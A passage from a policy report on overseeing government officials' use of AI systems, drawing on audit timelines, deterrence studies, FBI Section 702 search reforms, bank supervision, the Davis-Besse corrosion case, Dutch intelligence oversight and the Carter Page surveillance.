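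The danger from those messages had passed by the time the aircraft returned, nineteen days before the review began. People outside the group might never have learned of the messages without the mistaken invitation. Some messages had also disappeared because group members had set them to delete automatically. Hegseth declined an interview and gave a written statement, and the IG had to rely partly on the text in The Atlantic. If an official misused an AI system through a private account, an IG could have the same trouble getting records, since the audit log would belong to a company or might not exist.

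### The four timelines compared

| | The act | First public alarm | Review | Published findings | What could still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VA contract tool** | March 18, 2025: DOGE engineer finishes the tool | June 6, 2025: ProPublica describes its errors | June 13, 2025: senators ask the IG for a review | June 6, 2025, by ProPublica | Most cancellations, but not missed care |
| **Treasury access** | January 30 to February 6, 2025 | February 1, 2025: press reports | February 6, 2025: IG opens an audit; GAO agrees to investigate on February 12 | April 28, 2026, by GAO; June 8, 2026, by the IG | Weak safeguards, but not the email |
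| **Minab strike** | February 28, 2026 | March 5, 2026: Reuters reports probable US responsibility | March 2026: formal military inquiry; June 2026: IGs' review of the war | Military findings unpublished by November 26, 2026 | Faulty target data, but not the deaths |
| **Signal messages** | March 15, 2025 | March 24, 2025: The Atlantic | April 3, 2025: IG opens a review | December 4, 2025, by the IG | Future use of the app, but not the disclosure |

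In all four cases, journalists reported the problem before any official reviewer published anything. Any quick reversal or block came from the agency's own staff, its leaders after a leak, or a judge. The official reviews came later and mostly established what had happened, which is valuable but doesn't stop a decision.

These four cases are not a fair sample. They are well documented because they were prominent, and prominence probably made some steps faster and others slower. Reporters and senators were watching, so the alarm may have come sooner than it would for a quiet abuse in a classified program, but reviewers may move more carefully when the subject is a Cabinet secretary. The cases also cannot show how often IGs act in time, because a misuse that an IG stopped early would be less likely to make the news.

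None of these cases involved an attempt to seize power. The contract tool was a hurried response to a presidential order, the strike appears to have been a mistake, and the Treasury's IG found no violations of law that would amount to fraud. People planning a coup would have much stronger reasons to destroy logs and mislead investigators. The cases are therefore better evidence about careless or improper conduct than about the extreme scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

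### How long an audit takes

The completed reviews in these cases took eight to sixteen months. The Signal review lasted 245 days, and the VA office's review of AI chat tools lasted 240. GAO published its Treasury report 440 days after agreeing to investigate, and the Treasury's IG took 487 days.

These figures are not an average for all IGs, which would be hard to work out from the offices' regular reports. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), for example, lists the 62 audit reports and other products that the office issued in six months, but not when work on each began. An average would also mean little, because the list mixes complex audits with annual checks of financial statements and short letters about how cities spent pandemic aid.

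The Treasury audit gives a better idea of where the time goes. The office announced it in February 2025 but did not begin fieldwork until May. Fieldwork lasted until March 2026, and the report followed in June. The office reported that nobody had refused it information between October 2025 and March 2026, so obstruction does not seem to explain the length of the later stages. The government shutdown in the fall may have delayed the audit. Staffing may also have slowed it, because the office had 154 full-time employees to cover almost everything the Treasury does apart from collecting taxes.

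The audit also covered a lot of ground, including both whether the bureau controlled access properly and whether it made payments correctly. Five of the nine recommendations dealt with matters unrelated to access, such as duplicate payments and invalid taxpayer numbers. Treasury OIG also found that, since 2004, one payment system had failed to check international payments against a list of people with overdue debts. This work was useful, but readers who wanted to know what DOGE had done had to wait for the whole audit. An office facing possible misuse of an AI system could publish a narrow report on access first and cover the rest later.

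Even a narrow audit would have been too slow to stop the Treasury employee, who had access to payment data for six days. To finish in that time, an audit would have had to start on the first day and run about 80 times faster than this one. No plausible increase in staff or funding would make an audit that fast.

The Treasury also had a backlog of 219 open recommendations from its IG on March 31, 2026, the oldest dating from February 2020. One came from an April 2025 audit that found the department's intelligence office had no AI capabilities and faced barriers to adopting them. In December 2025, Treasury OIG added the adoption of AI to its list of the department's most serious management challenges. If the intelligence office adopts AI before dealing with the remaining recommendation, the IG may have to start again with a different system.

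A slow audit can still catch a failure that goes on for years. If a Defense Department auditor had begun examining the target database at the end of 2019 and taken as long as the Treasury's inspector general did, the report would have appeared in the spring of 2021, almost five years before the strike on Minab. The auditor would only have needed to notice that analysts were recording corrections in a tool that the people choosing targets did not see, even without finding the school itself.

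## Whether the prospect of a later audit deters misuse

An audit that comes too late to stop one misuse can still deter others. An official who expects an inspector general (IG) to read an AI system's audit log next year may decide not to make an improper request today. If this happened often enough, it would matter much less that audits take a year or more.

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between what a person would gain by breaking a rule and what that person can expect to lose. The threat of punishment works if:

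*chance of being caught × penalty > gain*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official would gain 10 by using an agency's AI system to dig up damaging facts about a rival, and that the penalty is 100. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, the expected penalty is 30, which is more than the gain. The official has good reason not to misuse the system, even though seven in ten offenders would not be caught.

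The sum changes when a successful misuse protects the person behind it. An official who helps a president win an election unlawfully may receive a pardon, or find that the next attorney general has no interest in the case. If success shields the official with probability 0.8, the penalty follows in only a fifth of the cases that auditors uncover:

*0.3 × 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 6*

That expected penalty is less than the gain of 10, so the threat no longer deters. Auditors would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.5 to restore deterrence. If the shield worked nine times in ten, better auditing alone could not deter anyone, because even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 10, equal to the gain.

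People who misuse the AI are protected from prosecution only once their plan has succeeded, so it matters when auditors find the misuse as well as whether they do. A 0.3 chance of being caught in the first month carries the full expected penalty of 30 if prosecutors are still free to act. Two years later, the same chance may carry an expected penalty of 6 or zero.

The condition also assumes that officials know they are breaking a rule and weigh the risk of a penalty. An official who believes the country is in danger may accept the penalty, and one who mistakenly thinks the request is legal won't consider a penalty at all. That mistake explains much of what went wrong at the FBI.

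### When later sanctions suffice

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared punishment after harm with rules set in advance. He was writing about lawsuits over private risks such as accidents and pollution, rather than audits, but his reasoning extends fairly naturally to officials.

Holding people liable for harm after it occurs lets them choose their own precautions, which is useful because they often understand their activity better than a regulator does. Liability is also cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with the harm that occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

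The approach fails when the person responsible could not pay for the damage. Someone with $50,000 to lose has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident than a $50,000 one. It also fails when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who harmed them. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both methods, and that the balance should depend on how strongly each of these considerations applies.

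Later sanctions are probably enough to deter a caseworker from looking up a neighbor's benefits with an AI tool. The harm is limited, the log records the search, and the caseworker could lose their job. Requiring approval for every search would cost a lot and prevent little. But both of Shavell's reasons for acting in advance apply to a senior official who uses a frontier model to expose informants, because no fine or prison sentence could match the harm, and the informants may never learn who gave them away.

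Shavell's point about knowledge still favors reviewing new technology after people have used it. A regulator who doesn't understand what a model can do may forbid harmless uses and overlook dangerous ones, while an auditor can at least see what people did with it.

### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Some of the best evidence that the threat of an audit changes officials' behavior comes from an experiment in about 600 Indonesian villages, reported in Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). Each village was about to build a road with money from a national development program and would normally have had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly selected some villages to be told, before construction began, that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

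Olken then measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used these to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that and the village's reported spending as missing money. Guaranteeing an audit cut the missing money by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% of spending to under 20%.

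That is a large effect for one announcement, but more than two-thirds of the money that would have gone missing still did. One reason is that an audit does not guarantee a penalty. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely gave prosecutors enough to bring a case. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have changed form. Olken separately tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average.

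In 2003, Brazil's federal government began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal funds. Because the lottery picked some places more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Their model attributes most of the reduction to a greater fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences, rather than to voters.

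The two results measure different effects. Olken's fall of 8 percentage points, or roughly 30%, came from making an audit certain. The Brazilian fall of 8% is proportional, and it measures the added effect of a past audit when every municipality already knows that the lottery might select it. If the lottery itself discouraged corruption everywhere, the Brazilian estimate would leave out that effect.

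Some of this should carry over to senior officials in secret programs, since people respond to a higher chance of an audit even where punishment is uncertain. An IG could borrow the Brazilian method and choose AI systems or individual users' logs by lottery, so that no official could count on being left out. The hiring of relatives in Indonesia suggests that officials would likely move their improper requests to a personal account or a tool that keeps no log.

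The conditions that made the audits effective are harder to reproduce. A village head could not dismiss the national auditors or classify their report, as American officials sometimes can. Brazilian mayors seem to have feared legal punishment most, but American federal prosecutors work for the same president as the officials they would have to charge. Evidence can also be harder to get, because an agency may hold the only copy of its log, whereas auditors could check the rock in a road without the village's cooperation.

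Both studies also measured the theft of money. An audit that prevents a third of thefts is a good use of public funds, but the same reduction in attempts to seize power would be far from enough, because one success might be irreversible.

### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

The NSA is a closer comparison, because its staff search secret data about people without their knowledge. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse of the agency's interception powers since the start of 2003. At least seven involved a spouse or a current or former girlfriend or boyfriend.

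| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time from first misuse to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Review of system audits or logs** | 4 | Four days in one case; the same calendar year in three |
| **Polygraph, or an admission shortly before one** | 3 | About seven years; about two years; not stated |
| **Admission in other circumstances** | 2 | The same calendar year |
| **Report by a colleague** | 1 | About five years |
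| **Agency or its compliance office, method not stated** | 2 | Under two years in one case; not stated in the other |

Log reviews caught misuse quickly. On the first day with access to the system, one service member searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and a review at the site found the searches four days later. The longest delay was about seven years, for an employee who looked up a girlfriend's telephone number in 2004 and admitted it in 2011, before a polygraph. Another employee targeted the phones of nine women over about five years, and stopped only after a woman in a relationship with the employee told someone else in the government that she thought her calls were being monitored.

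Twelve cases in more than ten years could mean that the threat of an audit deterred nearly everyone, or that auditors missed most of the misuse. We can't tell which from the letter, because nobody knows how many cases stayed hidden. But five of the 12 emerged through admissions or polygraphs, which suggests that log reviews did not catch everything. The FBI has a similar problem detecting breaches of the rules in its assessments, a type of early inquiry, because it relies on staff to report their own. The bureau itself thinks this probably leads to an undercount (GAO, 2026).

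Seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them, which for some may have meant giving up a career. Penalties for the others ranged from a written reprimand to a reduction in rank with two months on half pay. The IG recorded six referrals to the Justice Department but mentioned no prosecutions.

These people were satisfying private curiosity or suspicion, so they had fairly little to gain, and none is described as having power over the auditors. Some still misused the system. A leader who wanted to track political opponents would have more to gain and might be able to order someone else to run the search.

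The employee who looked up a girlfriend's number also tried to search for their own home telephone number. The threat of being caught had not deterred that search, but the system blocked it because the number belonged to an American. It allowed the search for the girlfriend's number.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The FBI's record shows what happened at an agency that had regular audits before it built such barriers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This includes messages that Americans send them. The FBI receives a small share of the collection and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address, but only if it has specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 it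 could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review these searches afterwards and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Their early audits found no significant problems, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). From about 2016 the lawyers found a growing number of improper searches, and in 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

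The FBI responded with new training and required staff to choose a justification from a menu. But in 2020 and 2021 the auditors still found improper searches for people arrested during protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

By then, audits had been exposing the problem for about five years without ending it. The division's lawyers thought that many of the staff responsible fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Others did not realize they were searching Section 702 data, because the FBI's systems included it in every search unless the user opted out. A "batch" tool made the problem worse by running thousands of searches based on one person's decision. An AI agent that carries out a long list of searches from a single instruction would create the same risk.

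Between 2021 and 2024, the FBI and Congress changed how the searches worked:

- **Default settings:** From the summer of 2021, FBI systems left out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it.
- **Batch searches:** From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. In 2023 the rule expanded to every batch.
- **Written reasons:** From the fall of 2021, staff had to explain a search for an American in their own words before seeing the results. Some found ways around this, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring the explanation before the search could run.
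- **Sensitive subjects:** From March 2022, the Deputy Director had to approve searches for politicians and journalists, among others.
- **All Americans:** In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and told the Justice Department to audit all of them within 180 days.

Among the searches the auditors reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after the 2024 law. Between 2019 and 2021, searches run in batches included tens of thousands that were improper. After lawyers began approving every batch, the auditors found only two that failed the standard.

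### Deterrence, design and counting

The number of searches fell even more sharply than the error rate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes the counts, originally counted every search, including repeats. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* for 2023 instead counts each distinct search term once, and applies that method to earlier years. The older figures below come from CBS News' *FBI's Warrantless Searches Of Americans' Data Plummeted Following Reforms, Report Finds* (2023), and the latest from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

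| Twelve months to November | Old method, with repeats | New method, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | | 852,894 |
| **2021** | More than 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| **2022** | About 204,000 | 119,383 |
| **2023** | | 57,094 |
| **2024** | | 5,518 |
| **2025** | | 7,413 |

The new method gives lower totals, but the decline appears under both methods. Between 2021 and 2022, the count fell by about 94% under the old method and 96% under the new one.

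The 2021 starting point is more misleading than the method. About 1.9 million of that year's searches came from one investigation, in which the FBI was looking for potential victims of foreign hackers. Without those searches, the count would still have fallen by about 89% the following year.

Another counting rule exaggerates how many Americans the FBI searched for. If one term in a batch of 50 refers to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. So when the bureau ran fewer batches, the drop in the total overstated the drop in Americans searched for. It ran 51 batches in spring 2022 and none in winter 2023–24.

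Most of the real decline probably came from the design changes. Searches dropped immediately after the FBI stopped including Section 702 data by default, and the surveillance court saw no other explanation. Many of the searches that stopped were ones staff had never meant to run.

The timing also counts against deterrence as the main cause. The FBI introduced escalating penalties for careless searches in June 2023, after the yearly count had fallen by more than 90%. Staff had known before then that auditors might review their work, yet improper searches had kept increasing.

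Fear of punishment may have contributed to the later decline. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that staff talked about "FISA jail", meaning what happened to colleagues who ran improper searches. The staff interviewed by the IG's office said others were afraid, but none said they were reluctant themselves. ODNI also cites "individual caution" as one reason the count remained low in 2025. But the 2024 approval rule added paperwork to every search during the same period, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to fear.

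The fear seems out of proportion to the penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one more employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Most of the rest were honest mistakes such as typing errors, so the low number does not mean the FBI was lenient. But in one of the six cases, an employee had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification, and the FBI treated even this as only negligence.

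Deterrence can also discourage proper work. Several officials worried that FBI staff were avoiding searches that might reveal a threat, and some witnesses said colleagues had decided that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". Nobody has measured how many useful searches the staff have skipped. If an agency punished every mistaken use of an AI system, careful employees might similarly stop using it while determined abusers carried on.

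### What the Justice Department's inspector general concluded

The IG's 2025 review covered the first year under the new law. The department's lawyers had checked 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user had not narrowed the search as required, and 18 because the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), later put the compliance rate at 98.9%.

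The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches for Americans. It would not say that the problem was over, because one year was too short to judge given the FBI's history. The office also relied on Justice Department lawyers' judgments and did not examine individual searches.

The IG's office credited oversight with exposing the earlier violations and prompting the reforms. That seems right, and it is a strong argument for auditing after the fact. The audits did little to deter violations before 2021, but they gave the court and the department's leaders the evidence to demand a different system. The reforms came too late for Americans whose names the FBI searched in the meantime, but they helped those who might have been searched next.

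Even the new system missed some searches. A filter in the FBI's main database let users pick out the people who had communicated with a particular phone number or email address. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of the filter and decided that each use counted as a separate search. The database had not recorded those uses, so nobody could check them afterward. The lawyers suspected that some involved Americans and so lacked the required approval. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with proper logging.

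The threat of an audit cannot deter misuse that leaves no record, at least once users realize that it leaves none. The department's lawyers could not have found the filter in the logs, and they had no direct access to the database. They discover such features by watching FBI staff at work during visits and training. Auditors of an AI system would need to do something similar whenever an agency added a tool, to make sure the log recorded what the tool did.

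The FBI's own audit office has also been weak. Its national security team had three employees and three contractors to review every search for an American, and more than a dozen positions were vacant. In 2025 the FBI moved the office into another division and eliminated the post of the senior official who ran it. The legal requirement for the Justice Department to audit every such search was due to end by April 20, 2026, although the IG's office recommended that the department's lawyers continue the audits.

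It is unclear whether the improvement has lasted. Section 702 expired in June 2026 (Pergram, 2026, *Lawmakers scramble as FISA fight comes at the worst possible time*). In September the government was nearly two weeks past a legal deadline to declassify an opinion from the surveillance court (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Laperruque (2026, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*) alleges that the administration has misused Section 702 and is breaking the law to conceal it. If officials can keep a court's criticism secret beyond the deadline, they have less reason to fear the next audit's findings.

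## Whether overseers on the spot or in advance stop harm

The FBI's searches under Section 702 improved most after lawyers and supervisors began approving them and the bureau changed its software. Banks, nuclear plants and intelligence agencies have also had overseers who work on the spot or give consent in advance, some for decades. These overseers have had clear successes, but in several well-documented failures the harm went ahead even though an overseer was present or had consented. Some overseers did not see or understand the problem, and others saw it but did not use their power to stop it.

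### Banks that lost their supervisors

Supervisors spend the most time on banks already in trouble, so it is hard to tell from ordinary data whether they make banks safer. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that change the supervision of some banks for reasons unrelated to those banks' condition.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a drop in supervision that began in September 1983. At the time, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 S&Ls between them. Later in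 the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three S&Ls.

Federally chartered S&Ls in the district had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. They compared how the two groups changed after the move. Their main measure of risk was the share of assets in commercial property loans, construction loans and certain subsidiaries, which were newer and riskier investments for S&Ls than home loans.

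That share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, averaged over the period after the move and adjusted for local conditions and each S&L's finances. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points. The S&Ls in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster. The average S&L's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have bankrupted many S&Ls.

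These S&Ls looked slightly safer than the others because their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose a little as a share of assets. But much of that capital came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about one percentage point relative to S&Ls elsewhere. Someone who read only the official reports would have missed the decline. An agency that reports on its own AI system could mislead a distant overseer in the same way.

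By a rough calculation, the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also found that failures in the district cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions.

The oil industry's boom and bust does not seem to fully explain the risk-taking, though oil was important in much of the district. S&Ls in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not take the same risks.

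In early 1986, the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. They and the local staff referred more than 500 matters to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. The newcomers had no inside knowledge of the institutions. This suggests that a large team of strangers can still have an effect, which is encouraging for proposals to rotate overseers.

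However, the study measures the effect of presence and authority together. Supervisors could press an S&L's board to correct a problem, and officials in Washington could remove managers or issue orders. The examiners, a separate staff who read the books, could not ask for corrections. An embedded overseer who could only read an AI system's logs would resemble those examiners, and might have less effect than the study suggests.

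Distance also seems to matter. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, closed some of its field offices. They used old internal telephone directories to trace the offices from 1984 to 2014, then compared banks that had lost their nearby office with other banks in the same metropolitan area.

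Banks that lost a local supervisory office cut their ratio of capital to assets by an extra 3.7%, which would take a ratio of 8% down to about 7.7%, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). They did so by raising dividends 10% more than unaffected banks did, and two to three years later more of them failed. The effects were stronger where the closure gave supervisors a longer drive to the bank.

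*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans and had more stable results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

These studies are good evidence that people behave differently when capable overseers are nearby. But the studies concern private companies taking legal or semi-legal risks for profit, under a government that could close them. An official misusing an AI system may have a political goal and may outrank the overseer. Banking also has standard measures of risk, such as capital ratios, but no comparable measure shows whether an agency is using AI to target its critics.

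### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank in California had a full supervisory team when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, then reviewed its own performance. Supervisors had 31 open findings, or problems they had told the bank and its parent company to fix, about three times as many as at similar firms.

Some of these findings concerned the weaknesses that brought the bank down. It had invested large, mostly uninsured deposits in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's list shows that on November 2, 2021, supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed the risk of withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, internal audit and risk management. In November 2022 they issued another about how it modeled interest rates.

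On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when the state regulator closed the bank. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 85% of its deposits. In 2008, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days. Supervisors had no time to investigate and fix anything during the 2023 run, but they had issued the six findings on withdrawals 16 months earlier.

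Supervisors were slow to do anything stronger. In the fall of 2021, the team considered giving the parent company a failing grade for governance but held back because a previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. In August 2022, supervisors downgraded the company and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that would have committed it to fixing its problems. More than seven months later, they had not delivered the memorandum. Several offices had to review the draft, and staff waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

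Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they warned the company to expect a separate agreement about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

More staff did not solve this problem. In 2021 the Federal Reserve approved a team of 20 people, up from about eight, but the new team needed time to learn about the company and had inherited its favorable ratings. The company had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and was already a large bank by the time it got a large-bank team. An agency's use of AI could outgrow its oversight in the same way if a small pilot spread across the agency before anyone assigned more people to watch it.

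The supervisors' overseers did not notice the problem either. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. Board staff also took part in the supervision they were grading, which is close to the self-review that government auditing standards warn against.

The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own conduct in 2023, and it attributed part of the delay to a 2018 law and to policies under earlier leadership. Faster enforcement might not have saved the bank. Still, supervisors had the evidence and the authority to push much harder than they did.

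### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tried placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Since 1977 it has stationed them at every plant, and they give their findings to the plant's managers (NRC). The commission can fine an operator, order changes or shut a plant down. These inspectors are the model for some proposals to station auditors inside AI companies.

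In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

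The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the resident inspectors knew of several signs:

- **Leaks:** The rate of unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after the company repaired a faulty valve.
- **Acid:** The company had to clean the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. They had seldom needed cleaning before.
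- **Clogged filters:** Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters also collected rust particles.
- **Photographs:** A company official said he had shown one inspector a report with pictures of rust-colored acid on the vessel's lid in 2000.

The inspector did not remember the pictures, but said they would not have seemed important at the time. None of the inspectors knew what the signs meant together, so they did not pass on everything they saw to specialists who might have known. The regional office also had vacancies and was busy with plants it considered worse. It rated Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, which meant fewer inspections.

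A clear rule for shutting down did not help. If anyone found a leak in the vessel itself, the plant had to close within 36 hours. But for leaks of unknown origin, the limit was one gallon a minute, and this leak was far below it. The inspectors felt reassured because the leak was under the limit, although the trend should have worried them. If a rule suspended an AI system only after, say, 100 unexplained searches in a week, an overseer who saw the number rise from 5 to 40 might feel similarly reassured.

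The NRC later came close to using its power to stop the plant. In August 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but never issued it. Instead, they agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown in mid-February.

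The NRC's own inspector general investigated this decision and concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money, and that it seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in waiting until February, and that inspections later confirmed their predictions about the cracks. The staff had not known about the corrosion, so Meserve thought it unfair to judge them by it.

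Meserve was right that the staff should not be blamed in this decision for a hole they did not know about. But GAO found the decision hard to defend even on the evidence about cracks. The NRC's estimate of the risk exceeded the level it normally accepted, and GAO's experts thought the true risk was even higher. The agency also took more than a year to explain its decision in writing.

The compromise did bring the shutdown forward by about six weeks. The NRC later estimated that the vessel's lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months after mid-February. If the lowest figure was correct, the lid would have failed about two weeks after FirstEnergy's original shutdown date.

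In its 28 years up to 2004, the NRC issued only one enforcement order to shut down an operating plant, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. This suggests that the agency found it much easier to act on a plain violation than on an uncertain danger. The power to order a shutdown may still have had some effect, since operators may give in to avoid an order, as FirstEnergy partly did.

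Davis-Besse is also a famous failure, and cases where inspectors prompt a plant to replace a worn part do not make the news. The program is changing too. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) noted that the NRC had "rebaselined" its reactor oversight process as part of a wider revision of its rules, and questioned whether the agency had considered the changes' combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

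Like a reactor, a frontier AI system is too complex for an overseer to check every part. But FirstEnergy did not want a meltdown, and rust does not change to avoid detection, while an official who misuses AI may make the signs look routine.

### Binding supervision in the Netherlands

A Dutch law in force since July 1, 2024, moved part of the control of government hacking from before an operation to during it. Under the Netherlands' 2017 intelligence law, the responsible minister must approve a hacking operation, and an independent committee, the TIB, must then find the approval lawful before the operation can begin. A second committee, the CTIVD, supervises what the intelligence services do after that, but under the 2017 law it could generally only report what it found.

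The Dutch government argued that this system was too slow against foreign state hackers, who often switch from one server to another. The services might get permission for one server and find that the hackers had already moved. The new law applies to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs directed at Dutch interests, and it makes three main changes:

1. The TIB still reviews an operation at the start, but the services may add new servers and devices used by the same target without returning to it.
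2. The CTIVD supervises these additions while the operation is running. It can order the services to stop and to delete data they have collected.
3. The CTIVD also takes over from the TIB the review of technical risks, such as the chance that a hack damages someone else's system.

The government can appeal both committees' binding decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court. The law lasts four years.

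Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan, which would remove much of the technical review before an operation began. If a hack damages a hospital's computers in its first hour, an order to stop it an hour later does not undo the damage. Supervision during an operation suits harm that builds up gradually, such as the collection of data about people who have nothing to do with the target.

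The Dutch law combines approval in advance with supervision during use. Some uses of frontier AI would need the same combination, because an AI agent may connect to new tools and databases many times a day and no committee could approve each change. Because the operations are secret, outsiders can judge the law's design more easily than its results. The CTIVD can also use its new power only after it notices a problem, and a similar American body would face constitutional limits on who may block the executive branch.

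### Court approval of the Carter Page surveillance

In the United States, the FBI normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it can wiretap an American for intelligence purposes. The court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017. A different judge signed each order, and any of them could have stopped the surveillance by refusing.

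In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his past meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and the renewals left out doubts about those reports. One of Steele's main sources had contradicted parts of them in an FBI interview.

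When the FBI checked whether Page had been a source for the other agency, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been one, and later pleaded guilty. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the surveillance, but found the staff's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later told the court that the evidence for at least the last two orders had been insufficient.

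The judges had the power they needed but could not see what was missing from the application. In most such cases, the court hears only from the government and reads the application rather than the files behind it. The target does not know about the case and so cannot object. An inspector general with access to the files found the errors, but reported them more than two years after the surveillance ended.

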